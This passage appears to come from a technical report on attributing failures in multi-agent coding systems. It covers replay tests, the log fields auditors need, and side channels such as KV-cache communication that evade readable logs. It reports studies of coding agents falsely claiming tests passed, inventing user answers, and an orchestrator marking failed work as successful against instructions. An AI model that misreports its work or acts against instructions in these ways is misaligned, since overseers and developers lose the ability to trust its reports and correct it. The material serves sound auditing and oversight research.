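Better use of the log's structure also helps. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report gains in step accuracy of 3.45 points on the longer Who&When runs and 4.40 on the shorter ones over the previous best method. For the logout fault, their method would work roughly as follows:

1. Find where the failure became visible, which is the finished login feature logging users out.
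2. Work backwards through the steps that supplied information, from the browser timer to the client subagent and then to m3.
3. Go forwards again and label what each step did to the error: introduced it, passed it on, changed it or corrected it. Look separately for loops.
4. Keep at most four suspects, and leave out steps that only repeated an earlier mistake.
5. Ask a model whether correcting each suspect would have saved the run.

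*CoLFA* (2026) likewise organises the log around handoffs, so the auditing model can compare related steps even when other agents' steps come between them. This suits a coding run in which server and client subagents work at the same time and their records interleave.

### Why the exact step is hard to name

Sometimes an auditor can't single out one faulty message. The login feature would have worked if the orchestrator had told the client subagent in m3 to expect seconds, or had told the server subagent in m2 to send milliseconds. The auditor can confidently name the orchestrator as the agent at fault, but m2 and m3 are equally good candidates for the faulty step.

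The answer also depends on how the decisive step is defined. Liao and colleagues define it as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. By that definition, m2 is decisive because the orchestrator sent it first. Chen and colleagues define it as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was responsible for catching the mistake, they blame the step where it failed to do so. Here, that would be the step where the orchestrator combined the two halves without comparing their units, if comparing them was its job.

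Human experts also disagree about which agent and which step caused a failure. When annotators first labelled TraceElephant independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

Errors near the start of a run can be especially hard to find. Magentic-One, one of the three systems in TraceElephant, has an orchestrator that plans the work and revises the plan as it goes. Attribution was right for 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of its runs, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. An orchestrator's bad delegation often comes early and causes no visible trouble until another agent has built on it.

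Acting on a wrong attribution can damage working code. Shaikh and colleagues report an incident in which two components caused a failure but the system sent five back for repair. The agents for the three unrelated components broke working code. Giving a person a shortlist to inspect carries less risk than automatic repair, and a system that can't identify the component responsible should be able to report that.

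### Inserted errors and real ones

The highest scores are on failures that researchers created on purpose. For each of the 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and inserted an error there. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, says they kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. This gives better evidence of cause than an expert's opinion, because the same run succeeded without the error.

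*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program trained to find these errors. The program compares the words and word fragments in each step with those in the other steps of the same run, then picks the step that most resembles known errors. It needs no language model and takes about nine milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor.

| Failed runs | Exact step |
|---|---|
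| Inserted errors, Who&When Pro | 90.9% |
| Real failures, shorter Who&When runs | 37.5% |
| Real failures, TraceElephant | 27.1% |

The program beat the other trained methods on all three sets, but the drop from 91% to 27% is a reason to distrust any score based only on inserted errors. An inserted step may differ in style from the steps around it. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, the program still found 86.8% of the inserted errors, so most of its accuracy came from something other than the steps' subject matter.

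The program also did poorly on inserted errors from agent frameworks it hadn't trained on, finding 49.0% of them, compared with 49.4% for always guessing the last step. An operator would therefore need labelled failures from its own coding system, and would need new ones after changing the harness. A ranked list is more useful than a single guess, since the program's top three choices included the right step 77.8% of the time on the shorter Who&When runs.

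### Replaying a run with one message changed

An attribution is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. A replay can test it. Suppose the auditor suspects that the server subagent added the forbidden column because m2 left out the ban. The test has these steps:

1. **Write the smallest correction.** Add the schema ban to m2 in the user's own words and change nothing else.
2. **Restore the starting point.** Put back the files, the database and the server subagent's context as they were just before m2 arrived, and select the same model version and settings.
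3. **Keep the earlier steps fixed.** Use the recorded outputs for everything before m2. If the orchestrator wrote its messages again, they would differ in other ways too.
4. **Run the original several times.** Deliver the old m2 and count how often the subagent adds the column before the test passes.
5. **Run the corrected version the same number of times** and count again.
6. **Try a harmless change.** Add a sentence of similar length that has nothing to do with the schema. If it also prevents the column, the subagent may be reacting to any change in wording.

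Repeated reruns are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose the subagent adds the column early in 60% of runs, whether or not the message forbids it. A single rerun with the corrected message would still avoid the early change 40% of the time, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the missing ban was the cause. Five reruns would all avoid it by chance only about 1% of the time.

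Rerunning the original message matters just as much. If it leads to an early change in only 10% of runs, it would produce five clean runs 59% of the time, so five clean runs with the corrected message are weak evidence that the correction helped. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 90 runs of each version.

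Restoring the files may not reset state stored elsewhere. In the system that Shaikh and colleagues studied, an event log outside the workspace kept events from earlier attempts. A test that required exactly one event failed because the log contained three, although the code was correct. An auditor replaying the login run has to reset the session database, any queues and any outside service that the subagent contacted, or replace them with recorded responses.

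Replay has given only modest gains so far. Chen and colleagues let an auditing agent test its suspicions by rerunning individual steps of a failed run, which raised its step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% overall. On the 44 SWE-Agent runs, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 34.1%, a gain of two runs. Replay could test only the steps that the agent had already picked from the log, so it couldn't help if the right step wasn't among them.

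The method by Liao and colleagues avoids replay by asking a model to judge what a correction would have done. That may be adequate for the time unit, because anyone can work out that the timer would be right if the client subagent had treated the number as seconds. The judgment is weaker evidence about the schema ban, because the model would have to predict whether another model would have obeyed the ban.

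### Which log fields each method needs

Chen and colleagues tested how much worse an auditor does when parts of the log are missing. In the table below, "setup" means the task's instructions, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. "Inputs" means all the information available to each agent when it acted.

| What the auditing agent could read | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
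| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the setup | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Missing inputs reduce step accuracy most. With outputs alone, an auditor can see that the server subagent changed the schema but not whether it had been told not to. Chen and colleagues reviewed the original Who&When logs, which contain only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of cases a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from them.

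Knowing the correct result also helps the auditing agent. Without it, the agent's step accuracy on full logs fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. A user's complaint about being logged out supplies some of this information, so the harness should store the complaint with the run.

The full message record contains most of what these methods need. The table below lists the fields that matter for each.

| Method | Fields it needs | Does it work without message text? |
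|---|---|---|
| Rule about test results | The claim, the test's name and the linked command record | Only if the claim is in a readable field |
| Loop detector | Tool name, arguments and a hash of the result | Yes, if tool calls are readable |
| Statistical warning | Sizes, times, senders and the order of steps | Yes |
| Model judge before delivery | The message and the user's request | No |
| Model that reads the log after a failure | Every agent's inputs and outputs, and the setup | Much less well |
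| Trained ranking program | The text of each step, its agent, and labelled failures from similar runs | No |
| Replay | The context, files, tool results, model version and settings at the chosen step | Only if the auditor replaces the whole message |

### What remains possible with metadata alone

When a provider encrypts the messages, as OpenAI does in its multi-agent system, a monitor on the developer's machine can't read them before delivery, but it can still block tool calls and commits. If the tool calls are readable, a developer who knows about the ban can detect the early schema change from the order of events, without reading m2.

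Metadata gives only weak clues about which step to inspect. Duan and colleagues tested a ranking method that uses eight features of how a run executed and ignores what the agents wrote. On the shorter Who&When runs, it ranked the right step first 21% of the time and in the top three 61% of the time. Always choosing the first three steps of each run would have included the right step 52% of the time.

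The type of error is also hard to identify without the text. When Duan and colleagues hid the text of the chosen step from the part of their program that classifies errors, the share of runs in which the program identified the correct agent, step and type fell from 77% to 44%. The part that finds the step could still read everything, so an auditor with only metadata would do worse.

Replay also becomes less informative, because a developer who can't read m2 can't add one sentence to it and hold the rest constant. The developer can still start a new server subagent from the same files with a fresh message that includes the ban. If the subagent often changes the schema anyway, the project needs a permission rule on `db/`, whatever m2 contained. If it leaves the schema alone, the developer knows that a clear ban works, but not whether the orchestrator sent one.

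## Whether the messages are true and complete

A developer who can read every message and prove that nobody altered the log may still draw the wrong conclusion, because the messages can be false or incomplete. The server subagent might report "all tests pass" without having run them, or the client subagent might get the time unit from a notes file and never mention it in a message.

### How often coding agents misreport their work

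Four recent studies examined whether coding agents' reports matched their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that developers agreed to share. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, used a model to judge sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of each run.

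| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 162 of 435 (37.2%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports that the run's own records contradicted | 9 of 61 (14.8%) |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections that involved inaccurate reporting | 22.6% of 16,118 |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions in which an agent severely oversold its success | 1.8% of about 8,600 |

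The rates differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, while Transluce counted only cases that were blatant or had serious consequences. Tang and colleagues could count only misreports that a developer noticed. None of these figures is the probability that a given report is false.

The agents seldom invented the work altogether. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes after the agent had made real edits and passed tests. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the user's pull request tracked. Another filtered a code checker's output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms.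 No fixes applied." and reported "All clean", although that line doesn't show whether the checker found errors.

Claims of success need the most checking. In *AgentSWE*, 40 of the 61 final reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted nine of them. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Four of the nine false reports claimed success for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

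Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it has completed a task, but that it goes along with instructions to state low-harm falsehoods more often than recent Claude models do. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries from the system card for the earlier Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are test results, so they can't be compared directly with rates from ordinary use.

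In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of developers' objections between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of objections fell over the same period, so the agents weren't necessarily misreporting more often.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reports to people, because Tang and colleagues merged subagents' output into the main agent's turns, and Yang and colleagues leave reports between agents for future work. Individual cases show that the same problem affects agents that rely on each other:

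- **Invented decisions.** Transluce describes an agent that had to ask a user 16 questions, but a broken tool returned an empty answer to each. The agent made up the answers and saved them in a file that later agents would treat as settled.
- **A failure marked as a success.** In another session from the same study, an orchestrator noticed that a subagent had failed, made the changes itself, and marked the work as successful against its instructions.
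- **A guess that became a fact.** In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent delegated an investigation of silent audio. The assessment that came back suggested that one component might be responsible. The agent's final report presented this as the established cause, much as agents in the sales workflow turned one manager's opinion into an approval.

### Checking a report against the records

Suppose the server subagent reports: "Session expiry is finished. I ran the full test suite and everything passes. The schema is unchanged." An auditor can check each claim separately:

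| Claim | What to check | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ran the full test suite" | Command records | The subagent ran only `test_session_expiry` | False |
| "Everything passes" | Test result and time of the last edit | The test passed at 10:20, but the subagent edited `expiry.py` at 10:24 | Unsupported for the final code |
| "The schema is unchanged" | File changes and the live database | No file under `db/` changed, but a command added a column to the development database | False |
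| "Session expiry is finished" | The user's request and an end-to-end test | Nobody ran an end-to-end test | Unsupported |

An unsupported claim may still be true. The edit at 10:24 may have changed only a comment. The harness can check the claim by automatically rerunning the test before it delivers the report.

The evidence for a claim has to come from the version and conditions the claim is about. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. In another, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent told the user the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

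Test logs can also mislead. If a subagent pipes the test output through a command that keeps only the last five lines, the Bash shell by default returns that command's exit code. The log can then show 0, which means success, even though the tests failed. The harness can avoid this by running the tests itself, without the pipe.

Even if a test did pass, it may have checked too little. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. One reported that its single test passed, but its code failed all three of the study's hidden tests. The study flagged 15 reports as overclaiming but confirmed only 13 after review, so flagged reports need checking too.

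Software can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that takes a report and the records that preceded it, picks out the checkable claims and looks for evidence about each one. They tested it on 2,356 claims, and their percentages imply the following counts:

| Method | False or unsupported claims found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with a guide to common kinds of misreporting | 421 of 484 | 63 | 42 |
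| The same model, asked only to find unfaithful claims | 289 of 484 | 195 | 78 |

About 91% of the detector's alarms were right, compared with 8% in the earlier monitoring example. The share was higher largely because faults were much more common here, at about a fifth of the claims. The researchers warn that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors.

To find what a report leaves out, which checking each claim won't reveal, the auditor has to list every failed command, deleted test and edit outside the subagent's own files from the records, then see whether the report mentions them. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false claims because the judge had to check the whole transcript. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims could teach them to leave out real achievements. A report that omits every doubtful statement would pass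 a test for false claims but give the orchestrator little useful information.

### Information that bypasses the messages

A side channel is any route other than logged messages by which agents affect each other. Inherited context is one example. If the client subagent starts as a fork that inherits the orchestrator's conversation, the orchestrator may write only "build the browser half as we discussed". An auditor needs to read the inherited conversation too to understand that message.

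Some coding systems save notes in memory for later runs. A note from March might state that session times are in milliseconds. If that is wrong when the client subagent reads it in December, the December trace won't contain the source of the mistake. Each memory entry should therefore include the agent and run that created it.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list shared memory and shared context among the threats to such systems. They also warn that the detailed trace of one agent may show only part of a chain of tool calls that continues in another agent. They compiled the list with generative AI and expert review, and didn't measure how often these problems occur.

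Agents also pass information through commit messages, code comments and the names of tests. The documentation subagent in the migration example got its false claim from a commit message, although nobody had addressed that message to it. Shared files work the same way. Suppose the server subagent keeps notes on its plans, and the harness logs every time an agent reads or writes a file:

| Time | Agent | Action | File | Hash of contents |
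|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | server | Write | `notes/session.md` | a1f3 |
| 10:06 | client | Read | `notes/session.md` | a1f3 |
| 10:09 | server | Write | `notes/session.md` | 7c20 |
| 10:12 | client | Write | `client/session.js` | e58b |

The 10:04 version of the notes gives the lifetime in milliseconds. At 10:09 the server subagent changes this to seconds, but the client subagent doesn't read the file again. No message mentions the unit, but the file-access log shows that the client subagent was working from an old version. The harness has to keep the contents of both versions as well as their hashes, because the first won't be in git if nobody committed it.

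A file-access log can also cover more than the subagent read. When a subagent searches the whole repository for `session_lifetime`, the search program may open thousands of files, but only the matching lines reach the subagent. The auditor can find those lines in the saved input to the subagent's next model call. Because a model works only from its context, the saved input shows what the subagent received through any of the side channels described so far. The file-access log then helps identify which agent wrote that material.

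### Agents that pass numbers instead of text

Researchers are developing ways for agents to communicate without text. As a model reads, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model stores these in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce later tokens without processing the earlier ones again. When agents exchange text, the sender has to write its message one token at a time, and the receiver has to read it and build its own cache. The new methods give the receiver some of the sender's internal numbers directly, often the cache itself.

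Passing a cache between agents is simplest when both run the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the cache for the receiver's instructions and renumbers the positions into one sequence. The receiver then continues as if it had read both the sender's context and its own instructions. According to *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), LatentMAS (2025) passes on the cache from every layer, including what the sender built up while reasoning in internal states instead of words.

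*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) connects different models by training a network to translate one model's cache and merge it with the other's. It reports accuracy about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than exchanging text, and an average speedup of 2.5 times. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, point out that this method needs both models to share the same context, which agents usually don't. Their method sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments where the models had different contexts, it was 8.5 times faster than text and raised the rate of exactly correct answers by 23%.

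The field is growing quickly. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers 18 main methods of this kind, and *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) describes another that works across model families. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that passing caches instead of text between agents on the same model has consistently improved accuracy on tests of mathematics, common sense and code generation.

A text log of such an exchange could include the sender, recipient and time, but it would contain no readable message. The harness could save the numbers, but they take up far more space than text. In a model with 32 layers that each store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, the cache for a 500-token message takes about 66 megabytes, while the text takes about 2 kilobytes. Some methods send much less, such as only one layer of the cache.

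Suppose the server subagent passes its cache to the client subagent, which still gets the time unit wrong. The auditor can't search the cache for the word "seconds". Restoring the saved cache and rerunning the client subagent would show whether the mistake recurs, but the auditor couldn't correct one sentence and test the effect. A model could describe the cache's contents, but the description would be new text and might be wrong. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that would show whether anyone changed a cache in transit, but not what the cache means.

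It is unclear whether any deployed coding product communicates this way. According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, agents in the systems described earlier exchange text, though OpenAI encrypts it. Developers who use a model through a provider's API normally can't read or replace its cache, so the provider would have to build this kind of communication into its own service.

### What an incomplete log can still reveal

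Incomplete logs still narrow the search. Suppose no time unit appears in the messages or in the client subagent's starting context. The subagent must have assumed milliseconds or picked up the unit from something it read later. If the file-access log lists four files that the subagent opened before writing the timer, the auditor can check those instead of the whole run.

This works only if the auditor knows what the log covers. If the harness lost five minutes of messages, the missing unit could have been in one of them. Numbering the messages in order would reveal the gap, and the auditor could then consider separately whether the unit was in the lost messages.

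An auditor can also find false reports by comparing them with what the subagents did. If the server subagent adds a column and then reports that the schema is unchanged, the auditor knows the report is false and can check what the orchestrator did because of it. The mismatch alone doesn't show why the report is wrong. If a test failed and the subagent reported a pass, the auditor can read the output it received to see whether it misreported the result or the harness had cut off the failure.

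Investigators can sometimes work out what happened in a large incident even when some of the communication is missing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed the main events of a case in which agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files outside any intended channel, although its data lacked a small fraction of the communication.
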